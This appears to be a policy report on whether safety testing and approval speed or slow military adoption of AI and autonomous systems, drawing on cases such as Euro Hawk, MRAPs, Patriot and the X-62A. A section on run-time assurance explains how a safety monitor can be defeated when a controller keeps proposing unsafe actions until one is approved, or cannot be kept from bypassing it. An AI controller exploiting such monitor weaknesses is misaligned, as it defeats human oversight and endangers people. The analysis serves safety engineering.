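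Certification played a larger part in the failure of Euro Hawk, a German version of the American Global Hawk meant to intercept radio and radar signals from high altitude. Germany signed the contract in 2007 and received a test aircraft in 2011. The defence ministry abandoned the project in May 2013, after spending more than €500 million, because it expected certification for European airspace to cost another €500 million to €600 million. The manufacturers disputed that account.

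The main obstacles were that the aircraft had no approved automatic collision-avoidance system, a hazard in airspace shared with airliners, and that the German authorities lacked much of the technical documentation they needed from the American side. The missing documentation is weak evidence about the design's safety, since the US Air Force had flown Global Hawks for years under its own rules. Germany's federal audit office criticised the ministry for underestimating the certification problem and for carrying on too long after it became apparent. If the ministry had settled in 2007 what evidence the manufacturers must supply, it could have solved the problem more cheaply or abandoned the project earlier.

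Neither aircraft used AI in the modern sense, but AI developers face a similar difficulty when an assessor asks for documents they cannot produce for a neural network.

### Authority to operate, step by step

Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, follows an imaginary manager who needs an authority to operate, or security approval, for a commercial AI drone swarm. The process runs roughly as follows:

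1. The manager looks for an authorising official, a senior official with the legal power to accept the security risk. There is no central directory of them. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, and one real programme met a backlog of over a year.
2. The manager finds out what that official wants. The forms may sit on an internal website that takes weeks or months to get into.
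3. The programme classifies the system by how sensitive its data is.
4. It selects security controls, such as encryption or limits on who can log in. The standard catalogue has over 1,000, and several hundred apply to most military systems.
5. The contractor puts the controls in place and uploads evidence, often by hand.
6. An assessor checks the evidence. Methods range from a telephone call to a physical audit.
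7. The official decides. Some officials are responsible for hundreds of systems, and a missing document can send the whole package back.
8. The programme monitors the system and applies again when the approval expires, typically after one to three years.

Only the later steps can find a weakness in the software, but Carroll estimates that the first four take a disproportionate share of the time for a company seeking its first approval. The estimate rests on practitioners' accounts, and Carroll presents it as illustrative. Authorising officials also have an incentive to delay, because they are held accountable for security breaches but not for late systems.

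Much of the approval work is repeated. An approval covers particular people using software for a particular mission, so the same product needs another approval when a different unit uses it differently. Under a practice called reciprocity, the official responsible for the new approval can accept the assessment made for the first. But officials prefer different controls and paperwork, and programmes often give up on reciprocity and start the assessment again.

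The approval process suits frequently updated software badly because it examines one fixed configuration. Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, compared an approval to "a snapshot in time", but each patch then changes the software. If a developer releases a new version every four weeks, an approval that takes 12 months will be 13 versions out of date when it arrives, and one that takes 18 months will be 19 versions out of date. Significant changes after approval may need another review, but the rules do not define "significant" precisely, so a manager can either install an update and risk trouble later or leave troops with faults that engineers have already fixed.

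Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that faulty software had led to civilian deaths while critical fixes were "sitting on the shelf" awaiting approval. This is one person's recollection, but it shows how a safety review can make a system more dangerous. The risk grows as developers become able to fix their software faster.

### How long approval takes

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that a single authorisation takes 12 to 18 months. They also cite a mid-2026 survey in which no respondent reported a time under six months. Their description matches a survey of 200 Pentagon decision-makers that Second Front Systems, a software company, commissioned from the research firm GovExec Intelligence. The company published the main results in an advertisement, *Policy says move faster* (2026).

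According to the advertisement, approval times ranged from 12 to 18 months or longer, even though some respondents' organisations were already using reciprocity. Nearly all respondents (97 percent) thought more reciprocity would shorten approval, but 44 percent considered automatic reciprocity largely "aspirational" and 9 percent thought it impossible. Second Front sells a platform that speeds up approvals, so it benefits if approvals look slow. The advertisement also doesn't specify whether respondents counted from the contract, the first paperwork or the day the official received a complete file.

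Estimates of approval time depend heavily on when counting starts. Programme managers count from the contract, while authorising officials count from the arrival of a complete package. Carroll searched public and internal government sources for baseline figures and found none for the whole process or any stage of it. Some programmes advertise approval in a day or in 90 days, but they have usually already built the automated tools and relationships that make this possible. A cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects found that some took up to 36 months. A figure of 12 to 18 months is therefore a reasonable rough guide for a new system, though nobody has measured it properly.

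Even at the lowest figure, approval would take too long to meet Hegseth's 30-day target for new models if each version needed a full review. Approval could be shortened without reducing the testing of whether the AI works. Kane and Chaudhry distinguish security approval, which protects the network, from capability evaluation, which checks whether a model does what its vendor promises. They would give fast-changing models provisional security approval but keep capability evaluation as a separate, independent check.

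Carroll would also keep some security assessment before first use, because penalties can't undo a leak of sensitive data. Congress has already endorsed continuous authorisation, in which constant monitoring replaces much of the periodic review. The case for reform is strongest for the first two steps, where cutting the wait would not remove any checks.

### The senior review of autonomous weapons

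Some autonomous weapons need a further approval under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised by the Biden administration in 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

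The reviewers consider whether the weapon has been shown to work in realistic conditions and whether people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Steckler calls this wording deliberately loose. Weapons that attack only targets chosen by a person are exempt from the senior review, as are some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military needs.

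There is no well-documented public case in which this review stopped or slowed a weapon, perhaps partly because few weapons have needed it. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) suggested that the drone initiative might bring such decisions forward, but most of what Replicator delivered was the Switchblade, which relies on a human operator. Developers may also avoid designs that would need senior approval. If so, the review would be holding back some designs without causing a delay that appears in any schedule.

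Uncertainty about the rules may matter more than the review itself. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes continuing disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon. A developer who cannot tell whether the directive covers a product cannot plan for its approval. Trump's June 2026 order gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The deadline fell in early September, but no revised version appears to have been public by early December. Meanwhile, a Senate panel has approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Sullivan's argument that unclear rules make people cautious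 supports settling the directive quickly, whether the new version is stricter or looser.

### What troops lack while they wait

As GAO observes, each month of delay keeps troops relying on older, less capable equipment. The harm therefore depends on how much better the new system is than what they already have, how many people are waiting, and how long they wait.

The gap was fairly small for Fire Scout because an older version, the MQ-8B, flew from frigates in response to an urgent request from Africa Command and also served in Afghanistan. The Navy had postponed the MQ-8B's operational evaluation to meet urgent needs first, according to the U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2013). British troops likewise used leased Hermes 450s from 2007 while they waited for Watchkeeper. Germany had no such substitute because it had retired its crewed signals-intelligence aircraft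 in 2010. In 2020 it chose crewed business jets over another large drone, again partly because of certification.

A new AI system may be better in one respect and worse in another. Kane and Chaudhry report that in 2024 evaluations Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, although it works far faster. A month without such a tool means slower identification but may also mean fewer errors, so how much the delay matters depends on how much a commander values speed and accuracy.

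The best-known example of a delay that may have led to deaths is the slow delivery of mine-resistant vehicles to Iraq. In February 2005 Marine commanders in western Iraq urgently asked for 1,169 of these heavy trucks, known as MRAPs, whose V-shaped hulls deflect the blast of a roadside bomb. The Marine Corps sent more armoured Humvees instead. In May 2007, 27 months after the request, Defense Secretary Robert Gates made MRAPs the Pentagon's top purchasing priority, and thousands reached Iraq by the end of 2008. Franz Gayl, a civilian science adviser to the Marines, argued in an internal study that starting to supply MRAPs in 2005 could have prevented hundreds of deaths and injuries. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that the Marine Corps had mishandled the request.

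The number of lives MRAPs saved is still disputed. The Pentagon's programme office estimated up to 40,000 in Iraq and Afghanistan, roughly six times the number of American troops who had died in both wars by 2012. That estimate makes sense only if most of the people attacked in an MRAP would have died in another vehicle. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan compared casualties in Army units with different vehicles and concluded in *The MRAP Boondoggle* (2012) that MRAPs protected troops no better than medium-armoured vehicles costing about a third as much.

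Christopher Lamb and Sally Scudder, who had studied the programme at the National Defense University, replied that the vehicles were worth the money. Comparisons between units could understate how effective the vehicles are, because commanders may send the best-protected ones down the most dangerous roads. If Rohlfs and Sullivan are right, the earlier delay, when troops drove vehicles with little or no armour, did more harm than the wait for MRAPs, which caused far fewer deaths than Gayl believed.

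That wait happened because Marine Corps officials failed to act on the request, not because of safety testing. Once Gates intervened, the Pentagon ordered from several manufacturers at once and tested the vehicles during production.

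## Reliability, accidents and whether soldiers use a system

Sullivan's claim that safety work speeds fielding depends heavily on trust. It assumes that safety work makes systems more reliable, that users notice, and that they then use the systems more. Several experiments test how people respond when told that a system is reliable. There is much less evidence from real units, and most of it concerns drones and missiles that predate modern AI.

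### Does safety work make systems more reliable?

Testing improves reliability only when engineers fix the problems it finds, which they did not always do with Fire Scout. Tests also have to resemble the conditions in which troops will use the system. According to Steckler, limited early testing left the Switchblade munition unprepared for heavy jamming in Ukraine. Plummer (2025), in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, recalls military radios that passed every laboratory test and then overheated in the field.

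Skipping tests has sometimes gone badly. Steckler cites the M-16 rifle, which often failed after the US military rushed it to Vietnam, and body armour that the Army issued untested in the early 2000s. But Steckler also praises LUCAS, a cheap attack drone that flew in combat less than a year after its maker won the contract. A few chosen cases can't show how often haste leads to unreliable equipment.

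Known faults are harder to remove reliably from AI than from conventional software. An engineer can correct a faulty line of code, but changing how a neural network behaves usually means retraining it, which can create new faults. Steckler reports that training self-driving vehicles on crash data produced evasive manoeuvres so aggressive that they caused more crashes.

Language models are also hard to assess because a good result on one task is weak evidence of how a model will do on another. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark, HalluLens, on which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Models have changed a great deal since the benchmark appeared in 2025, so the wide range is more informative than the rates themselves. Testing a model for a particular job therefore gives better evidence of its reliability than general testing.

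### What users notice

Users can see some faults, such as a drone that cannot take off in wind, but rare faults are harder to notice. Suppose an AI system picks the wrong target one time in 50, that errors are independent, and that the operator recognises every one. The chance that the operator sees no error in the first ten uses is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 percent. The operator would need 149 uses to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error. Most operators would therefore see no errors in their first ten uses, just as they would with a system that errs one time in 500.

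Somebody therefore has to tell users what testers found about rare faults. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) studied how people respond to such information. In May 2025 they asked 236 cadets at West Point, a US Army officer academy, to judge whether the aircraft in ten pictures were friendly or hostile, showing each picture for seven or ten seconds. In most rounds the cadets then received advice from a supposed human analyst or AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still undergoing testing and training. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

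| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, adviser "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed AI advice when it was wrong (estimate for easier rounds) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Cadets changed 8.5 percent of their answers when they believed that the adviser was well tested and 4.6 percent otherwise, a nearly twofold difference. It made little difference whether the adviser was a person or an AI. Civilians barely responded to the description of the adviser's testing. The ratio between the cadets' two rates is more trustworthy than the rates themselves, because the paper also reports that cadets changed 14 percent of their answers after advice, which is too high to be an average of the two.

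The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so the adviser described as "extensively" tested was no more accurate than the other one, and the cadets were responding only to the description. This supports Sullivan's view that news of testing can increase use, but a supplier might get the same result by merely claiming to have tested a product.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the cadets' better judgement. That is plausible, but the cadets were also better at the task, and they took part three years later than the civilians, after chatbots had made AI familiar.

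The civilians came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults, which *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes in full. Across that sample, people changed their answers 23 percent of the time, and the description of extensive testing raised the rate by less than two percentage points. The description had less effect on people whose general trust in AI was below the median, so news of testing may have the least effect on the sceptical users whom Sullivan hoped to win over.

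Senior officers seem to care about accuracy. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each rated a series of imaginary AI systems whose features varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for moderately precise systems and 0.70 for the most precise. That gap is less than half a step on the five-point scale the officers used. They also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when it was under international regulation. Lushenko told the officers how precise each system was, but in real life they would have to find this out.

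### From trust to use

In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, a warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update. A defence official told Steckler that the captain was unsure about using the AI system in combat. Steckler blames a lack of doctrine and training. If that is right, the captain's doubts delayed a system that was ready to install, and training would have sped up its fielding more than further tests.

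However, the story has only one source, an unnamed official, and omits what the software did and how thoroughly the Navy had tested it. A captain facing missile attacks might reasonably postpone any software change, since a failed installation could weaken the ship's defences.

Army helicopter units had more specific reasons for leaving their drones behind. From 2014 the Army paired Apache attack helicopters with the Shadow, an older surveillance drone. Some units later went to war without their Shadows, and one company commander explained that the units had "more reliable and lethal" surveillance aircraft. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that Apaches could. It also gave busy helicopter crews more to do. The Army nevertheless kept the pairing until 2025. In 2021 it named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment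 to the scheme.

This is good evidence that users abandon equipment that performs badly, at least when they have something better. But the Shadow had already flown hundreds of thousands of hours, and infantry brigades had valued it. It was unsuited to its new job, and more tests of the drone alone would not have changed that. An early trial with Apache crews might have exposed the problem before the Army spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars.

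Distrust can also limit the use of AI that recommends targets. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

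This study is large for its field, with 2,015 participants. A reader of Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study, wondered whether people behave differently when they know researchers are studying them. The result suggests that a better interface can increase use even if the system is no more accurate. Researchers at the Australian Army Research Centre, who tested participants in realistic simulations, suggest that people may sometimes disregard an AI aid's information entirely.

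Security practitioners think highly of testing, but that does not show that it speeds adoption. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 practitioners, most of whom had worked for the US government, between April and July 2026. Of these, 74 percent gave model testing and evaluation four or five out of five for how well it would reduce catastrophic risks from AI. On the choice between speed and safety in AI development, 38 percent wanted a balance, 32 percent leaned towards safety and 29 percent towards speed.

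In written answers about what would help or hinder military use of AI, survey respondents most often mentioned a workforce that understands AI. Roughly a quarter of the answers about obstacles cited slow procurement. The published results do not measure whether people use a system more after seeing its test results. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, supported the survey.

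Plummer, a former defence official, argues that operators' trust is the only kind that matters in combat, and wants Congress to require an assessment of it before an AI system goes into production. This would add a requirement to a process Plummer already considers too slow, though it might stop the Pentagon from buying systems that nobody will use. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, similarly treats buying AI and building troops' trust in it as separate problems.

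If equipment is cheap and its failures are obvious, soldiers can find out whether it works by using it. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

### Use without proven reliability

Soldiers also use equipment that nobody has shown to be reliable, because they have orders or no alternative. Marines in Vietnam carried failing M-16s because they had no other rifles. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) warned that officers may approve AI systems they do not trust. Convenience also encourages use, since GenAI.mil spread much faster than training in how to use it.

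Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators may also defer too much to language models, because the models give articulate recommendations with precise coordinates. In the same article, they predict that operators will distrust and bypass models whose weaknesses nobody has mapped. Both are possible, and the effect of testing on speed depends on which happens. If operators bypass poorly tested models, testing gets models into routine use sooner. If operators defer to them, the models reach routine use quickly without testing, and testing has to be justified by the harm it prevents.

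Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. It includes following wrong advice and failing to act because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to accept it. Either tendency can cause deaths. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that information.

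Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, because they know enough to feel confident but too little to see its limits. Their results broadly fit this. The estimated chance that someone changed an answer after AI advice was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, 25 percent among those with a middling amount and 16 percent among those with the most. If the same holds for soldiers, a short course on AI could make them rely on it more, and only longer training would make them more careful. But the survey compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through training.

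The experiment is also weaker evidence of bias than it first appears. It mainly measured how often people changed their answers, and changing an answer was often the right thing to do. Participants identified only 53 percent of the practice pictures correctly, barely better than guessing between two options, so they had good reason to take advice.

The West Point study measured errors more directly. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it less than half as often as civilians did. The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this probably overstates their aversion. The cadets' 516 trials roughly match the total number of easier rounds in which they had AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to change.

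Greater reliability can encourage automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A system that is right 99 times out of 100 gives its users little practice at catching its mistakes. Safety work can therefore increase trust and speed up use while making users less likely to notice the faults that remain.

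Accounts of Israel's war in Gaza disagree about how far this happens in combat. Kane and Chaudhry cite a +972 Magazine investigation of Lavender, a system that flagged some 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers estimated that it was wrong 10 percent of the time, which would mean about 3,700 people, yet reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made within seconds are probably incorrect, and they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders chose to accept. In either account, heavy use did not depend on users believing that the system was nearly always right.

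### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path matched the criteria for one. The battery's crew checked for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft but received none, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and fired.

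The British inquiry found that several weaknesses had combined. The criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad because they covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq might use. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture of air traffic. The Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice at recognising false alarms.

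According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), Patriot units then kept their launchers on standby as a precaution, so that the system could not fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April operators saw what appeared to be an incoming ballistic missile, and their headquarters ordered them to make the launchers ready. The software was still set to fire automatically, so the battery launched without a separate order to shoot, destroying a US Navy F/A-18 and killing the pilot. The people involved did not realise that making the launchers ready was now the decision to fire.

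A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot batteries had operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. Automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units, which created millions of chances to misidentify one. If there were two million such chances, an error rate of one in a million would produce two accidents on average. Few test programmes could detect so rare an error through trials alone.

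The task force recommended giving operators more control, which required changes to software, displays and training. The Army moved towards closer human supervision of firing but kept Patriot in service. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are bad at watching automation for long periods and stepping in at the right moment. If he is right, requiring human approval helps only when crews have the information, training and time to disagree with the machine.

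### The Navy's drone boats

Two accidents in US Navy tests in mid-2025 had a more direct effect on a contract. In August, Reuters reported that a drone boat had stopped unexpectedly during a test off California. While officials tried to fix the software, a second drone boat hit it, rode up over its deck and fell back into the sea. The boats came from two American companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat pulling it. The support boat's captain was thrown into the water but survived.

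Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and separate software that steered them autonomously. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, a supplier of that software. The Navy did not abandon drone boats, for which Congress had just set aside billions of dollars.

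The accidents happened during testing, before anyone depended on the boats in combat. Some of the problems arose from interactions between different companies' products, and tests of each product alone could easily have missed them. The pause was a delay, but the faults would have been harder to deal with after the Navy had sent the boats to operational units.

### When an accident halts use

The severity of an accident does not reliably predict whether the military will stop using a system. Patriot stayed in action after killing three allied aircrew, while nonfatal accidents halted work on the drone-boat contract. The main difference was what the military stood to lose by stopping. Patriot was defending troops against Iraqi ballistic missiles and commanders had no ready substitute, whereas the military had no immediate need for the drone boats.

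Commanders can also restrict a system without withdrawing it. After a V-22 Osprey crashed off Japan in November 2023, killing eight people, the US military grounded its whole fleet of the tilt-rotor aircraft for three months. When flights resumed, the aircraft at first had to stay within 30 minutes of a suitable airfield. The Navy also grounded Fire Scout for months after its accidents in 2020. During both groundings, commanders could use other aircraft for much of the work.

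Preventing an accident therefore tends to save the most time when the military can most easily do without the system. When commanders in a war keep using a faulty system because they need it, safety work may save many lives without saving much time. An accident can still slow the fielding of the next system if troops become wary of similar technology, but the Patriot and drone boat cases don't show how large that effect is.

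People also have to connect an accident with the system that caused it. A collision between boats is easy to see, but a wrong AI recommendation may be one of several errors behind a strike. During the 2026 war with Iran, a US strike hit a school in Minab. Kane and Chaudhry put the number killed at 156, including 120 children, and Steckler puts it at more than 175 children and teachers. Kane and Chaudhry say the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, not to a distinct AI error. They also say nobody knows how many of Maven's identifications during the campaign were correct. Without a record of its accuracy, a faulty AI system could stay in use because nobody had traced an accident to it.

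## Engineering that makes frequent changes safe

Engineers have to repeat most tests and approvals whenever a system changes. A few safety tools, once built and certified, reduce the checking that every later change needs. This kind of safety investment is the most likely to speed up fielding, because work done once saves time on each later release. But such tools guard against only some kinds of fault, and building them can delay the first release.

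### How run-time assurance works

In commercial aviation, engineers must show that the worst failures are "extremely improbable", which means fewer than one per billion flight hours. No test programme can fly that long, and engineers can't trace a neural network's behaviour through its code. Run-time assurance avoids the problem by limiting what the network can do, so the safety case doesn't depend on predicting its every action.

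Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe how the method works. In an aircraft, the following steps repeat throughout the flight:

1. The main controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, proposes an action such as a steep turn.
2. A monitor reads the aircraft's position and speed and predicts whether a backup manoeuvre could still keep the aircraft within its limits.
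3. If it could, the proposed action goes ahead unchanged.
4. If not, a simple backup controller takes over and, for example, levels the wings and climbs.
5. The main controller gets control back once the aircraft is safe again.

The prediction is the difficult part, because a vehicle can be within its limits and already certain to break them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but braking will not save it. If a vehicle can slow down by *a* metres per second every second, and the wall is *d* metres away, it can stop in time only if its speed *v* satisfies

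*v² ≤ 2 × a × d*

With *a* at 8 and the wall 50 metres away, the highest safe speed is about 28 metres per second, or 102 kilometres per hour. To apply this rule, the monitor needs the distance, the speed and the strength of the brakes, but no information about how the main controller set the speed.

For that reason, only the monitor, the backup and the parts they rely on, such as sensors, need full certification. According to Hobbs and colleagues, certifying these parts gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and engineers do not have to repeat the certification when they change that controller. They add that developers should still have some confidence in the main controller. An aircraft whose software kept triggering the backup might never crash, but it would complete few missions.

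The US Air Force already uses the method to protect human pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system the Air Force had begun installing in 2014 then rolled the wings level and pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

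A sudden takeover is acceptable in an emergency, but it can spoil a manoeuvre that is only slightly too aggressive. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler version that blends two commands:

*command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command*

The number λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe region. In September 2024 the team flew the system on a modified F-16 with a human pilot, who deliberately tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and position. The system passed all 14 test points in five flights. The g-force exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft took a moment to respond to commands. Engineers therefore need to set limits with a margin. The designers also intend the system for AI pilots, but these flights did not test it with one.

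### What a monitor cannot check

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions engineers must meet to replace the main controller without losing the guarantee. The controller must be unable to bypass the monitor. The monitor's error rate must also cover every action it would approve at a given moment, and checking proposals one at a time is not enough.

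Suppose a monitor wrongly approves 5 percent of unsafe actions, its errors are independent, and a controller keeps proposing unsafe actions until the monitor accepts one. The chance that an unsafe action gets through is 40 percent within ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 92 percent within fifty. A monitor that was good enough for a controller that made single proposals could therefore fail with a newer controller that tries many options.

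Wan and colleagues also prove that a monitor cannot be both reliable and useful if its sensors can't distinguish between two situations that call for different actions. Their proof concerns the control of machines, but the same reasoning applies to identifying targets. If images of an armed group's pickup truck and a farmer's truck are identical, a monitor that approves 90 percent of attacks on the armed group's trucks will also approve 90 percent of attacks on farmers' trucks.

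Better sensors would help with some of these cases, but in others the deciding fact, such as whether a former military building is now a school, is not visible from the air. A drone can stay inside its permitted area, above its minimum altitude and within its time limit, and still strike the wrong building.

Some rules on weapon use can be reduced to simple limits. A monitor could block a weapon from firing outside an approved zone or when a friendly aircraft is in the way. Such limits reduce the harm from a bad choice of target, but they don't make the choice correct. A safe backup is also harder to find in combat. An aircraft in trouble can usually level off and climb, but a missile battery that holds fire may let a real missile through.

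### The X-62A and Air Combat Evolution

The F-16 that Singletary and colleagues used is the X-62A, or VISTA, the US Air Force Test Pilot School's two-seat jet in California. It can imitate the handling of other aircraft, and it has become the main American aircraft for testing AI pilots. According to The Air Current, an aviation news publication, engineers proved its protective system in the late 1990s, long before the AI was developed, and the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, steadies the jet and gives control to a human safety pilot.

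The Air Force upgraded the aircraft's computers for AI in 2022 but left the safety trips unchanged. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every AI test flight had therefore been rated "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than normal flying in an F-16.

AI first flew the jet in December 2022, in two programmes. One was Air Combat Evolution (ACE), run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early research for the Pentagon. ACE trained AI agents for dogfights, or close-range air combat. The other belonged to the Air Force Research Laboratory and dealt with combat at longer range. Officials published these figures:

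| Measure | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| AI test flights in both programmes, 1–16 December 2022 | 12 |
| ACE test flights, December 2022 to September 2023 | 21 |
| Lines of flight-critical software changed during ACE | over 100,000 |
| Time to switch from one programme's software to the other's | minutes |
| Time to update an agent with flight data and fly it again (laboratory's programme) | hours |
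| Time from installing the first agents to the first dogfight with a crewed F-16 | under a year |

AFRL itself reported the December flights and the two shortest times, and one of its officials credited the safety trips with making such quick changes possible. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) gives the figures for ACE. In the dogfights, the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off.

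The 100,000 lines, nearly 4,800 per flight, are a poor measure of how much the agents changed, because engineers can retrain a neural network to fly quite differently without rewriting any code. The time between changes is more informative. According to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily during the three periods of flight testing. Chris Cotting, the school's research director, said in Space War's *Modified X-62 helps accelerate tactical autonomy development* that a new control system normally takes years to put on an aircraft. On the X-62A the first installation takes a few months, and engineers can make later changes overnight.

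The best estimate of the total saving comes from DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), in which Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said that the X-62A allowed the programme to skip a planned phase with smaller aircraft, "saving a year or more". This is the estimate of the programme's own manager. It also covers the whole aircraft, including computers designed to accept new software, so the safety trips account for only part of the time saved.

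Have Remy, a later project on the same jet, worked in a similar way. In 2025 students at the school and engineers from Lockheed Martin trained dozens of agents to dodge missiles, and flew at least five of them in about six flights, according to Aerospace America. The crew loaded the agents onto a tablet, took off by hand and then let an agent fly. To go left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. Testers could tolerate such surprises because the crew took over whenever an agent exceeded its safety limits. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports that engineers could write, debug and test updates in hours, though the company has an interest in making its process look fast.

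These measures shortened testing, but none of the agents entered service. The weapons and missiles were simulated, and the safety trips hand control to a person in the cockpit, which a combat drone does not have. A drone's makers would have to develop and certify a backup that could bring it home without human help. ACE avoided that expense because the Air Force had paid for the safety trips more than two decades earlier.

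There is also only one X-62A. The Air Force wants more than a thousand Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside its fighters. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warned that testing on the X-62A was too slow and expensive for a fleet of that size. It also criticized the jet for not using real sensors. The Air Force has since partly addressed the sensor problem. In April 2026, an agent used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft, as Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

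ACE may still have brought fielding closer. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said its successes contributed to the decision to go ahead with the uncrewed jets, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* also reports that Gen. Mark Kelly, who had led Air Combat Command, expected pilots to resist the new aircraft unless they trusted them.

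### Simulation and shared test facilities

ACE's agents learned to fight in billions of simulated engagements, and only those that were routinely safe in simulation were flown. A simulator is expensive to build, but each further run costs little, so developers can put every new version through the same trials before it flies.

Simulation results are only as good as the simulation. In ACE's early simulations, the agents consistently beat human pilots, but nothing stopped them from overloading the aircraft's structure. The team added structural limits before the first flight. Hefron reported that the agents flew somewhat differently in the air than in simulation, though without major problems.

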